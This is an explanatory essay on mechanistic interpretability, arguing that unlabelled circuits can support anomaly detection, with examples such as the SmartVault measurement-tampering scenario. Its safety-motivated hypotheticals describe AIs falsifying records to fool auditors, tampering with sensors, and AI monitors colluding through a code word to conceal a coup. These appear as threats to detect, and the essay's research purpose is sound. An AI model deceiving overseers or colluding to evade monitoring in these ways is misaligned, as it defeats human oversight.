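# The safety value of interpretability explanations without human-readable labels

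## Circuits and the labels people put on them

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that examines the numbers inside a neural network as it runs to try to work out how the network produces its outputs. Developers design the training procedure, but training sets the network's weights and nobody decides what any single weight is for, so researchers work backwards from the finished network. Their explanations usually combine a *circuit*, the part of the network that produces a certain behaviour, with *labels*, which describe in words what the pieces of the circuit represent or do.

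Safety motivates much of this work. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes the hope that understanding how a model works internally will help people detect and control dangerous behaviour. Software can now find many circuits with little human help. Good labels are harder to produce, even when language models draft them, and a network may use concepts that people have no words for. So it matters how much of a circuit's value for safety would remain if researchers had only the unlabelled graph.

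### A network as a graph

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers for each token position, the *residual stream*. A standard layer contains attention heads, which carry information from one token position to another, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) block, which transforms the information at a single position. Each component takes the residual stream as input and adds its output to it, so the stream at any layer is the sum of the original input and the outputs of all earlier components. At the end, the model converts the stream into a *logit*, or score, for each possible next token.

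This additive structure lets researchers draw the model as a graph. A *node* is one piece of the computation, and an *edge* is a direct route from the output of one node to the input of a later one. Researchers choose how large the nodes are, and many studies use whole attention heads and MLP blocks. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) uses much smaller nodes, including single neurons, and each edge is one nonzero weight. This was practical because its models had been trained so that most of their weights are zero. In one of these models, the circuit that decides whether to close a Python string with a single or a double quotation mark has just 12 nodes and nine edges.

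Neurons in ordinary models are awkward to use as nodes because many are *polysemantic*, meaning that one neuron responds strongly to several concepts that look unrelated to people. A common explanation is that the network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many of them. Researchers therefore often use *features* as nodes instead. A feature is a direction or learned unit in the network's activations, the values that its components compute on a given input. Researchers commonly find features by training a small auxiliary network to rewrite the activations as a combination of a few units from a very large set.

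Barez and colleagues define "feature" in two ways. They first tie a feature to a concept that people can interpret. Their formal definition requires only a structure in the activations that predicts a concept and has a causal bearing on it, and the concept "need not admit a natural human description". Under the formal definition, a node in a circuit can be a feature even if it has no human-readable label.

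### Ablation, and what counts as a circuit

To learn whether a node matters, researchers *ablate* it. They replace its activity with a neutral or resampled value, let the rest of the computation run, and measure the change in the output. Zero is the simplest replacement, but later nodes may rely on the node's usual average. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (*Interpretability in the Wild*, 2022) got noisy results with zero, so they switched to the node's average over a set of reference inputs. This removes whatever varies among those inputs and keeps whatever they share.

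Activation patching instead uses the node's value on a deliberately altered input. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) explains that patching works in two directions. Putting the altered value into a normal run tests whether the node is necessary, and restoring the normal value in an altered run tests whether it is sufficient.

A circuit is a subgraph of the network's computation that researchers claim produces a given behaviour. They run a circuit alone by ablating everything outside it, and its *faithfulness* is how closely the result matches the full model. According to *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026), "circuit" meant a set of features and the weighted connections between them in 2020, and researchers later extended the term to cover heads and MLP blocks. Bayat Makou and colleagues use it for any sparse subgraph that recovers a substantial fraction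 of the model's performance on a task. Their definition doesn't mention meaning. Wang and colleagues stated that they wanted a subgraph people could understand, but their formal definition leaves out that condition.

### One circuit with and without its names

Wang and colleagues found one of the most studied circuits in the field in GPT-2 small, an early language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". This task is called indirect object identification because Mary is the indirect object.

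The researchers started at the output and worked backwards. At each step they patched in activations from sentences with three unrelated names, where no single name is the right answer, and looked for heads whose replacement weakened the model's preference for "Mary" over "John". An attention head compares a *query* from the current position with *keys* from that position and earlier ones to decide how much weight each position gets, then copies *values* from the positions with the most weight. Patching can therefore show whether one head affects another's queries, keys or values. The table lists the main patching findings beside the names the researchers gave. Head 9.6 is head 6 of layer 9, counting from zero.

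| Heads | What patching shows | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Act directly on the output and raise the score of the right name relative to the other | Name Mover Heads: copy a name from the sentence to the output |
| 10.7, 11.10 | Act directly on the output and lower that relative score | Negative Name Mover Heads: write against the name they attend to |
| 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Act on the queries of 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 | S-Inhibition Heads: turn attention away from the repeated subject |
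| Four earlier heads | Act on the values of 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 | Duplicate Token Heads and Induction Heads: signal that a name has occurred before |

Without the right-hand column, the circuit is a diagram of numbered components and their connections. A program can still run the circuit, ablate parts of it, or check whether it accounts for the model's output on a new sentence, but the program has no label connecting head 9.9 with names.

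The labels required separate experiments. The researchers saw that heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 gave most of their attention to "Mary", guessed that these heads copy whatever they attend to, and tested the guess by simulating perfect attention to a name. The name was then among the head's five highest-scoring tokens in more than 95 percent of cases, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head. A label carried over from earlier work can also mislead. Induction heads were already known to continue repeated patterns by promoting "B" after "A B … A". In this circuit, their output instead indicated where the repeated name had first occurred.

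An explanation of this kind can contain three separate things: which parts matter (the numbered heads and their connections), what each part represents or does (the labels), and what algorithm the parts carry out together. The algorithm for this circuit is to find all the names, remove the one that occurs twice, and output the one that is left.

A label for part of a circuit is a further claim about the network, and it can be wrong even when the circuit is right. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to list every subgraph, and they found 85 that computed XOR perfectly by themselves. For each of these, they found an average of 535.8 ways to read the neurons as logic gates that were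 consistent with the neurons' activity. Large language models may be less ambiguous, since the number of readings fell when the researchers trained a network on several functions at once.

### Human meaning that does not sit on the nodes

A circuit explanation still depends on human choices after the labels are removed from its attention heads. Researchers chose to study indirect object identification, wrote sentences that call for it, and decided what to contrast them with, and these choices affect which circuit they find. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, gives an example from this task. If the altered sentence swaps one name for a random one, the search finds the parts of the model that make the right name more likely than a random one, which is a different job from producing the right name in the first place.

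The choice of behaviour can also hide differences in how the model computes it. The standard method averages each edge's importance over all the example sentences and returns one circuit. As *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) points out, this treats every example as an instance of the same computation. If the model handles some sentences one way and some another, the method cannot show this. The human category "indirect object" has then shaped the result even though no node carries a label.

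People also judge outputs. The score in the "Mary" experiments is the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one, so somebody has to specify which name is right. A circuit search can avoid this. ACDC, a widely used discovery algorithm, measures an edge's importance by KL divergence, a measure of how far two probability distributions differ, so it only has to detect whether the output changed. Safety still requires a person, or a system that a person trusts, to mark certain outputs as bad or certain inputs as safe, because a subgraph can reproduce a model's behaviour exactly whether that behaviour is helpful or harmful.

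### Attribution graphs

The circuit in GPT-2 small covers a whole class of sentences. An *attribution graph* covers a single prompt and shows which features contributed to the output, and by how much. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed the best-known version at Anthropic. They first trained a substitute for the model's MLP blocks, built from features of which only a few are active at once. For a given prompt they add error nodes to make up for whatever the substitute gets wrong, and they hold the attention patterns fixed at their values in the original model. After that, each feature affects later ones linearly. The weight of an edge from feature *s* to feature *t* is

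A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t),

where a(s) is how active feature *s* is on this prompt and w(s→t) is the strength of the connection. The edges coming into a feature add up to its total input. Because attention is fixed, the graph accounts for the information that moved between token positions but leaves out why the model moved it.

The graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges. A pruning algorithm cuts the number of nodes about tenfold while losing around 20 percent of the behaviour the graph explains. The pruned graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

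The procedure needs no labels up to this point. People then read examples of text on which each feature is active, label the features by hand, and merge similar ones. On the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG", three features respond to the word "Digital" in different cases and contexts. Only the word's first letter matters for this prompt, so the researchers treated the three features as one. They also tried automatic clustering but found no method that could produce all the groupings they needed. The labels therefore help shrink the graph to a size that a person can follow, as well as annotating it. A program that used the graph directly would not need it shrunk to make it readable.

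### Decompose, describe, validate

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) sets out the usual order of work. Researchers *decompose* the network into parts, *describe* what the parts do and how they interact, and *validate* the descriptions by testing whether they predict the network's behaviour. If a test fails, they revise the decomposition or the descriptions.

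Circuit research follows a longer version of this sequence. Researchers choose a task and a way of dividing the model into nodes, then search for the subgraph that matters, which Sharkey and colleagues count as an "initial description step". Only then do they work out what each node does, through repeated rounds of guessing and testing, before a final check of the whole circuit. Description therefore comes in degrees. Identifying head 9.9 as important for a task already describes it a little, but saying that it copies names describes it much more fully. An unlabelled circuit has only the first kind of description. Validation is also narrower, because there is no claim about names or copying for an experiment to refute. Researchers can still test whether the subgraph reproduces the behaviour and whether any part of it is superfluous.

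Much of the field's software already produces unlabelled circuits. Manual circuit discovery, as Bayat Makou and colleagues describe it, includes a step for interpreting each component's role. Automated discovery scores edges, selects a subgraph and tests it, without that interpretive step. *MechRL* (2026), which trains an AI agent to find circuits, likewise automates "the search alone, not the interpretation of what each component computes".

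Whether that output is enough depends on how people want to use it. Sharkey and colleagues observe that some goals need little progress in decomposition or description, while others need a great deal. They suggest that flagging a model when it acts for abnormal reasons may not require deep descriptions of its mechanisms, as long as researchers can tell the mechanisms apart. Estimating the risk of a rare failure, proving that a model has some property, editing out a harmful behaviour and persuading a regulator may each require something different from an explanation. Which of these uses need the middle step, description?

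## The argument that a subgraph is enough

Erik Jenner, an AI safety researcher, argued in April 2024 that at least one of these uses, noticing when a model produces an output for unusual reasons, does not require description. The argument appeared in Jenner's introduction to a research problem called *mechanistic anomaly detection*. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which studies the theory of how to make AI systems do what people intend, had introduced the problem in 2022.

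A mechanistic anomaly is an input on which the model produces an ordinary-looking output through unusual internal computation. Mechanistic anomaly detection flags such inputs by comparing the model's internals with those seen on *trusted data*, inputs on which people are confident that the model behaves acceptably. In *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection*, Jenner and collaborators describe three components of a detection task: a function to watch, usually a neural network; a distribution of trusted inputs, on which its behaviour is assumed to be normal; and a distribution of untrusted inputs, which the detector must sort into normal and anomalous. The detector's builders may have examples of untrusted inputs, but they don't know which ones are anomalous. If they did, they could simply train a classifier to tell the two kinds apart.

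The definition has changed little since. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) assumes a defender who receives a trained network, knows nothing about its training, and has a small trusted set that defines "normal". The defender tries only to detect that an unusual mechanism is active, and then uses interpretability methods to examine the case. People therefore need descriptions only for the inputs that raised an alarm.

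### The diamond in the SmartVault

Jenner's main example is the SmartVault, from the Alignment Research Center's *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), a report on how to make a model reveal facts it has learned but that its outputs don't show. The SmartVault is a building that houses a diamond, and an AI can operate its equipment to stop robbers. In Jenner's simplified version, a camera points at the diamond. A neural network, the predictor, takes a proposed sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show afterwards. The operators generate many sequences, run the predictor on each, and carry out one that is predicted to leave the diamond in view.

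The operators care about the diamond, but they choose plans by the predicted camera image. The image usually shows whether the diamond is there, but a robber could put a screen in front of the camera that displays a picture of the diamond. The predictor would then correctly forecast an image of a diamond, so the operators would have no reason to reject a plan that led to this, and might even choose actions that helped hide the theft. Making sensors or checks indicate a good outcome without bringing it about is called *measurement tampering*.

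The predictor may nevertheless contain the information they need. Suppose the robber sets up the screen badly, leaving a strip of the real background visible at the edge, and the predictor predicts that strip correctly. It probably represents the screen in its activations and uses that representation to produce the image. A good explanation of why the network predicted this image would then have to mention the screen.

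For illustration, Jenner gives the predictor a simple structure. It first computes which of three things will happen: the diamond is safe, the diamond is gone and a screen hides the theft, or the diamond is gone and there is no screen. It then turns that state into an image, which is the same for the first two states. The operators have only a large network and don't know that it works this way.

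Understanding the whole predictor, including the parts that deal with tampering, is hard for people who don't know how somebody might tamper with the camera. So they study it only on inputs where they are sure there is no tampering, for instance action sequences they wrote themselves and understand. They find the parts of the network that distinguish a safe diamond from a plain theft, and the parts that turn this into an image. The rest of the network never seems to matter on these inputs, so their explanation leaves it out.

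This partial explanation is enough for a test. On a new input without tampering, the value of each node in the explanation follows from the values of the nodes that feed into it. On an input with a screen, this fails for at least one node, because a part of the network that the explanation omits is now responsible for the image. Although the operators still can't tell what that part does, they can tell that it had an important effect that it never had on the trusted inputs, which is reason enough to reject the plan.

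Now suppose someone erases all the descriptions, so that the node for "diamond is safe" becomes node 3. The operators can still run the same test, because they need only the values and the connections to check whether a node's value follows from its parents. Jenner concluded that the explanation has to supply "a subgraph, not human-understandable labels". Researchers could therefore run an automated circuit search without making the result readable. They could also consider explanations that can't be made readable, such as a statistical model of the network's activations.

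### The normal reason

Jenner's test is a concrete version of a more general idea in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022) by Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which describes his joint work with Mark Xu. ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge". Christiano starts from a *regularity* in the model's predictions: on a set of inputs without tampering, the diamond often appears to stay in the vault. This pattern calls for an explanation because it is very specific, involving millions of pixels, several cameras whose views have to agree, and an object that keeps its position and shape from one moment to the next.

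Christiano wants to explain the pattern without mentioning that developers trained the model to match reality, where diamonds stay where they are. Once training is over, the weights alone determine what the model does with an input, so it should be possible to explain the pattern from the weights and the inputs. Such an explanation is the *normal reason* for the pattern. When the model predicts a safe-looking diamond on a new input, one can then ask whether the normal reason still applies.

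Suppose the model simulates physics in detail. The normal reason the diamond appears on camera might be that the cameras pick up light from a stable arrangement of atoms, so each frame looks like the one before. During a heist, a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames. The image now stays the same because the robber studied the diamond and built something that reflects light in the same way. Christiano argues that the test would detect even a copy correct to the last atom. The atoms normally stay in place because small disturbances can't dislodge them, whereas the swap is an enormous disturbance that happens to leave the same arrangement behind. Christiano suggests that if an action did leave the diamond on camera for the normal reason, it would be plausible to say that the action wasn't theft.

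In mathematical form, let *f* be a function that combines the model with some property of its output, such as how safe the diamond looks. On the trusted inputs, *f* varies around an average, E[*f*]. For a new input *x*\*, the detector has to work out how much of the difference

*f*(*x*\*) − E[*f*]

comes from the mechanisms that account for the variation on trusted inputs, and how much comes from something new. This is more general than Jenner's subgraph test. A subgraph only divides the network into parts that belong to the explanation and parts that don't, while the normal reason could be a particular way of using parts that are always active.

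This argument does not require the explanation to be in words. The Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* describes the group's aim as finding mathematical explanations instead of natural-language ones. The difficulty has been defining such an explanation exactly. Jenner and collaborators noted that "anomalous mechanism" had no generally accepted formal definition, and that finding one was arguably the largest part of the problem. The problem remains unsolved. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), Michael Winer, a researcher at the centre, lists mechanistic anomaly detection as an optional part of its plans. He writes that nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and that the group has mostly set it aside while it works on explaining why models perform well in the first place. Christiano still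 believes in the basic idea, but he describes similar priorities in *Returning to ARC* (2026). He writes that the likely bottleneck is finding explanations at all, so the group has recently spent little time on how to use them.

Jenner's version avoids the problem of definition by counting an input as anomalous if a particular subgraph fails to reproduce the model's output on it, which a computer can already measure. This criterion is precise, but the inputs that meet it may not be the ones people are worried about.

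### Unusual reasons, inputs and outputs

Ordinary anomaly detection looks for strange inputs or outputs. Jenner chose the phrase "unusual reasons" to mark a difference from both. If a model's inputs or outputs are complicated enough, people may be unable to tell good ones from bad ones by looking. As Christiano puts it, the detector looks for outliers in how the model handles an input. A model can handle an odd input in the usual way. In the vault, for example, a robber might arrive with a kind of drill that appears nowhere in the trusted data, but if the door holds and the predictor reaches its answer by the usual route, the mechanism may be normal. A model can also handle an innocuous input in an unusual way, as with the screen, which produces a familiar image with an unfamiliar cause.

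Christiano gives a plainer example, in which a language model writes a story where a character answers a factual question wrongly. The model could write the same sentence because it lacks the right answer or because it represents the character as ignorant or dishonest.

Jenner describes two situations in which this difference would matter for safety. In one, AIs run a small company, and a human auditor checks that they do nothing illegal. Developers give the AI a component that predicts the auditor's verdict, and collect cases that they monitored closely enough to rule out attempts to fool the auditor. In those cases, the component predicts approval because the company did nothing too bad. If the AIs falsify their documents, the component may still predict approval, but an important part of the reason is now that the auditor won't spot the falsification.

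In the other situation, AIs monitor other AIs and report bad behaviour. Developers stage fake coups and train the monitors to report them. This fails if the AIs have a code word for telling a monitor that a coup is real and that it should keep quiet. The monitor would then output "everything is fine", as it does on an ordinary day, so nobody reading the output would notice anything. But the code word would be part of the reason for the output, which it never was on the trusted data.

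### A worked example with invented numbers

A small case shows what the subgraph test computes. All the numbers in it are invented. Suppose the SmartVault's predictor has six nodes:

- Node 1 represents whether a robber comes.
- Node 2 represents whether the door holds.
- Node 3 takes input from nodes 1 and 2, and represents whether the diamond is in the vault.
- Node 4 represents whether there is a screen in front of the camera.
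- Node 5 takes input from node 4, and represents what the screen displays.
- Node 6 takes input from nodes 3 and 5, and gives the probability that the camera will show a diamond.

A circuit search on trusted inputs returns nodes 1, 2, 3 and 6 with the connections among them. It leaves out nodes 4 and 5, which hardly vary when there is no screen.

To score an input, a program runs the predictor twice. The first run is normal and gives a probability *p*. In the second run, the program ablates everything outside the subgraph by giving nodes 4 and 5 the values they had on some other trusted input, and this run gives a probability *q*. The error is the KL divergence between the two answers:

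error = *p* ln(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)).

It is zero when *p* and *q* are equal and grows as they become more different. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024) uses the same kind of measurement on real circuits, comparing the full model with the circuit one input at a time.

| What happens | Full model (*p*) | Subgraph alone (*q*) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No robber comes | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.002 |
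| The door stops a robber | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.011 |
| A robber takes the diamond; no screen | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| A robber takes the diamond and puts up a screen | 0.96 | 0.05 | 2.71 |

The first three rows are trusted inputs. Suppose the operators score 1,000 more trusted inputs, find that the largest error is 0.04, and set the threshold at 0.05. The error on the input with the screen is more than fifty times the threshold. With nodes 4 and 5 ablated, the network predicts an empty vault, as it would for a plain theft, while the full network predicts a diamond.

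A monitor that checked only the outputs would have missed this, since 0.96 lies between the values for two safe cases. The plain theft is a bad outcome, but it doesn't trigger the alarm because the subgraph explains it well. The operators don't need the alarm for it because they can see the theft in the predicted image.

The node descriptions are for the reader. The program needs only the network, a list of nodes to keep, some trusted inputs to take replacement values from, and a threshold. Swapping the descriptions of nodes 3 and 5, or translating them into another language, would not change any number in the table.

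### Four premises

Jenner did not set the argument out formally, but it rests on four premises:

1. Researchers can find a subgraph that accounts for the model's behaviour on trusted inputs, and can check that it does so, without labels.
2. Behaviour that runs outside this subgraph signals danger.
3. The check never consults labels.
4. Labels are much harder to get than the subgraph.

If premises 1 to 3 hold, this kind of detection does not require labels. This matters in practice because of premise 4. If good labels were easy to produce, the argument would still be correct, but researchers might as well have the labels.

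Jenner presented the search in premise 1 as an open problem, since it wasn't clear which circuits to search or how to search them efficiently. The worked example assumes premise 2 by giving tampering two nodes of its own. Real networks may not separate tampering in this way, and Christiano expected that a model's honest and treacherous behaviour might "involve the same parts of the model". On premise 4, Jenner said only that explanations people can understand seem harder to achieve.

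Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) had already made a stronger version of that last claim. It warned that the behaviour of large networks might have no understandable interpretation, if most of what happens inside them is irreducibly complex, or might have one that is impractical to find. Much of the group's interest was therefore in methods that manipulate explanations formally, without any human or AI having to understand them. One proposal was to search for explanations of why a weak, trusted model and a strong, untrusted one act similarly, and to look for signs of deception in the structure of those explanations alone.

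### Does the check ever consult a label?

Premise 3 is true by construction for the simple test in the worked example. It is less obviously true for more demanding tests, such as Jenner's proposal to search for a circuit that performs well on trusted data under *causal scrubbing* (Redwood Research's method for testing explanations), and then flag any input on which the circuit performs much worse.

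In causal scrubbing, a hypothesis consists of a graph of the model's computation, a second graph that interprets it, and a mapping between their nodes. In one of Redwood Research's examples, the input is a list of three numbers, and the hypothesis is that node A checks whether the first number is greater than 3. The lists (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4) both pass that check, so if the hypothesis is right, A's activation on one list should be able to replace its activation on the other. The algorithm makes as many of these swaps as the hypothesis allows, and replaces the parts that are irrelevant under the hypothesis with their values on random inputs. It then measures how well the model performs.

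This test depends on a claim about what node A does, but the algorithm uses the claim only to sort inputs into groups that should be interchangeable for A. A table of group numbers would work as well as the phrase "greater than 3". As Redwood Research acknowledges, this means that if two features always occur together in the data, the test can't detect that someone has mistaken one for the other. So causal scrubbing doesn't use labels in the sense of descriptions in words, but it can use information about a node's role that a bare subgraph doesn't contain.

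Jenner's proposal also works without that information. If the interpretation puts every input in a group of its own, no swaps are possible inside the circuit, and the algorithm can only replace what lies outside it. This is the ablation test from the worked example. It is a weaker test because it can show that the circuit accounts for the output, but not that any node in it plays a particular role.

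Christiano sketched another check that works without naming the mechanisms, for cases where the trusted data may include some tampering. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that three mechanisms account for 60 percent, 39.95 percent and 0.05 percent of what makes the diamond look safe on the trusted data. The operators don't know which of them, if any, is tampering, but they prepared the data carefully and are confident that tampering explains at most 0.1 percent of the effect. Any set of mechanisms that explains at least 99.9 percent could therefore be the complete set of good ones. The two largest mechanisms form such a set, since together they explain 99.95 percent. If a new input makes the diamond look safe purely through the smallest mechanism, that set explains none of the effect, and the detector raises an alarm. It would also raise an alarm if the smallest mechanism were innocent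 but rare.

The operators made a judgement here, but about the dataset instead of the nodes. The 0.1 percent figure is only as reliable as their knowledge of how they collected the data. The SmartVault test also relies on human judgement, because someone has to understand the action sequences well enough to be sure that they involve no tampering. Someone also has to decide that the camera image is the output to explain, and how large an error should trigger an alarm. The algorithm works without labels on the nodes because people have already decided what counts as normal.

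This can go wrong when people can't judge the harder cases. A reader of Jenner's introduction raised the possibility that a model has learned to predict what a human observer, or a camera, would report, rather than whether the diamond is there. On trusted data, the report and the truth always agree. A circuit search on those data would return the circuit that imitates the observer, and when an observer is fooled, that circuit would handle the case as usual and no alarm would sound. Someone who could read the circuit might notice that it was modelling a person's beliefs.

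Jenner agreed that this was an important difficulty that the introduction had glossed over, and distinguished two situations. If people can establish the truth with enough effort, they may be able to build a trusted set so broad that flagging everything outside it is acceptable. If they can't establish the truth in some cases even with help from AI, the detector has to generalize correctly from easy trusted cases to hard ones, which requires something more. Jenner acknowledged that interpretability could meet this need, but also pointed to speculative alternatives based on how the detector learns. The objection doesn't refute Premise 3, because the check still uses no labels, but such a check can miss something that a label would have revealed.

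Jenner also conceded from the start that explanations people can understand have uses besides detecting anomalies. Jenner and collaborators wrote that benchmarks for anomaly detection "won't measure understanding at all", and suggested studying flagged inputs with interpretability tools to decide whether an anomaly was bad and to find faults in the detector. People can still act on an alarm that they can't interpret. In the example of the AI-run company, the alarm would prompt an audit too thorough to carry out every time. Jenner thought that if even that audit couldn't establish what had happened, the developers might have to treat the suspicious activity as malign.

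## Finding and testing a circuit without naming its parts

Automated searches already return unlabelled circuits, which is part of what Jenner's first premise requires. The reliability of these circuits is less clear, because they can change when researchers reword the prompts or use a different method to ablate the edges outside the circuit.

The search is an optimisation problem. Let p_G be the full model's probabilities for the next token. Let p_C be the circuit's probabilities when every edge outside it carries values from a *contrast prompt*, an altered version of the original. The ideal program would find the circuit C that minimises

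average over prompts of KL(p_G ‖ p_C), with at most k edges in C.

Without the limit k, the best circuit would be the whole model. A graph with n edges has 2ⁿ subgraphs, too many to try, so practical methods approximate the best circuit.

### Pruning, gradients and masks

ACDC, published in 2023, tests edges one at a time. It starts with the whole graph and works backwards from the output. At each edge it substitutes the value from the contrast prompt and measures how much the KL divergence grows. If the growth is below a threshold the researchers chose, ACDC permanently deletes the edge. Each decision therefore depends on which edges it has already deleted. The method needs at least one run of the model per edge, which is slow for a large graph.

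*Attribution patching* estimates the effect of an edge instead of measuring it. For a prompt x₁, a contrast prompt x₀ and an output score M, the estimate for edge *e* is

(a_e(x₁) − a_e(x₀)) × ∂M/∂a_e,

summed over the numbers that make up the activation a_e. The first factor is how far the activation moves between the two prompts, and the second is how fast the score changes as it moves. According to Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, two forward passes and one backward pass through the model are enough to score every edge.

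The estimate treats the second factor as constant, although it can change a lot between the two prompts. A refinement called EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients) instead averages the gradient at several points on a straight line between the two inputs. Researchers then average each edge's score over all the prompts and keep the edges whose average scores are largest in absolute value.

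EAP-IG gives every point on the line equal weight, even if the activation stays constant along most of it and jumps at the end. Wu and colleagues weight each gradient by how far the activation moved in that step. They proved that when a function is a sum of separate branches, their score always ranks the branches by how much patching each one changes the result, and that EAP-IG sometimes ranks them incorrectly.

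A third approach learns which edges to keep. Each edge gets a number *m* between 0 and 1 and carries the mixture *m* × (normal value) + (1 − *m*) × (contrast value). Gradient descent adjusts the numbers together to reduce the KL divergence, with a penalty for every edge that stays on. The program then rounds each number to 0 or 1. This accounts for edges that matter only in combination, which a method that scores edges separately can miss.

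None of these programs reads a description of a node.

### Scoring a circuit

The usual score is faithfulness, and Wu and colleagues define it with an example from grammar. A model should follow "The book on the table" with a singular verb and "The books on the table" with a plural one. Let M be the probability of singular verbs minus that of plural verbs, and let Q be the change in M when the input switches from the second phrase to the first. Then

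faithfulness = Q for the circuit ÷ Q for the full model.

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1. In an invented example, M rises by 0.8 in the full model and by 0.72 in the circuit, so faithfulness is 0.9.

A circuit can be faithful and still leave out parts that matter. In GPT-2 small, for instance, some attention heads take over copying the name when researchers ablate the heads that normally do it. Wang and colleagues therefore also tested *completeness*, which requires that removing the same nodes from the circuit and from the full model should change the performance of both by about the same amount. They also tested *minimality*, which requires that the circuit contain nothing superfluous.

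*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) uses a toy network to show that minimality has several meanings. The network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and six nodes. Node 1 copies x₂, nodes 2 and 3 copy x₁, nodes 4 and 5 compute x₁ XOR x₂, and node 6 is always 0. The output is the XOR of all six, which is 1 when an odd number of them are 1. The duplicates cancel, so the output always equals x₂.

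| Circuit | Kind of minimality |
|---|---|
| Nodes 1 to 5 | Quasi-minimal: removing at least one of the nodes (here node 1) breaks the circuit |
| Nodes 1, 2, 3 | Locally minimal: removing any single node breaks it, but removing 2 and 3 together does not |
| Nodes 2, 4 | Subset-minimal: no smaller part of it works |
| Node 1 | Cardinally minimal: no working circuit has fewer nodes |

A search that deletes one component at a time can stop at a circuit of nodes 1, 2 and 3 even though two of them are unnecessary. Hadad and colleagues proved that this search reaches a subset-minimal circuit if the test of faithfulness is monotonic, meaning that adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful.

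Causal scrubbing, the Redwood Research method that resamples whatever a hypothesis treats as irrelevant, gives its result as the share of loss recovered:

(L₀ − L_scrubbed) ÷ (L₀ − L_model).

Loss measures how badly a model predicts. L_model is the loss of the intact model, L_scrubbed is the loss after resampling, and L₀ is the loss of a baseline to which the explanation contributes nothing. If these are 3.0, 3.1 and 3.5, the explanation recovers 80 percent of the difference in loss between the baseline and the intact model. The Alignment Research Center has proposed another score, surprise accounting, that also penalizes an explanation for its complexity.

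Most of these scores are averages, but an anomaly detector has to judge one input at a time, and faithfulness is unreliable on single inputs. On one grammar prompt, Wu and colleagues found that a circuit with 31 edges missed perfect faithfulness by 0.27. When they allowed more edges, the gap rose to about 80. They attribute extreme scores like this to the division. On some prompts the full model's Q is close to zero, so a small difference between circuit and model produces a very large ratio. A detector that used this ratio would raise false alarms on those prompts. Using the plain difference between the two outputs avoids the problem.

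### How much the result depends on the search

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a circuit as an estimate from a sample and measure how much it varies. They first measured the effects of edges in GPT-2 small exactly, one prompt at a time. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often about half the mean, so even without approximation, an edge matters much more on some prompts than on others. With attribution patching, which approximates these effects, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

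They then drew 100 new datasets from the original by sampling with replacement and searched for a circuit on each. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of edges they share divided by the number that appear in either. The overlap averaged 0.56 across three language models and three tasks. They suggest 0.8 as a tentative minimum for calling a circuit stable.

The settings of the search mattered even more. One test used a Llama model with about a billion parameters, which had to complete a date range with a year later than the one in the prompt. Two settings of EAP-IG returned circuits of 28 and 10 edges that shared three edges, an overlap of 0.086. The two circuits matched the full model about equally well, disagreeing with it on 19 and 20 percent of inputs. The settings differed in how the program combined scores across prompts and in whether ablated edges received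 an average value or one from a contrast prompt. In a separate test on GPT-2 small, the researchers made the contrast inputs by adding random noise, and the circuit changed with the amount of noise.

Some of this instability may come from poor circuits. On the Llama model's other two tasks, the circuits had between 3 and 25 edges and disagreed with the full model on 69 to 82 percent of inputs. A search that kept more edges might have produced more stable circuits. Circuits like these would fail Jenner's first premise even if they were stable.

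Rewording is a more serious problem for monitoring. Wu and colleagues took 1,000 prompts from one task, written in several sentence templates, and identified a separate circuit for each prompt. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups. Circuits within a group overlapped substantially, while circuits from different groups shared almost no edges. Circuits also depended on the template in the other tasks and in a second model. Méloux and colleagues had found paraphrasing much less disruptive, with an overlap of 0.80. One likely reason is that they compared circuits averaged over whole datasets, which can hide differences between prompts.

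If an honest request in a new template runs through different edges, a detector that has learned the old ones will flag it. The operators could collect trusted data in more templates and keep a circuit for each, but they couldn't cover every way of phrasing a request. Training models to have mostly zero weights, as Gao and colleagues did, doesn't clearly help. Wu and colleagues tested those models on two coding tasks and found that the models still used different circuits for different templates. Greater sparsity increased the overlap between templates, but on one of the tasks the overlap with a different task's circuits grew by a similar amount, so the model may just have been reusing the same few neurons for everything.

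### Several circuits for one behaviour

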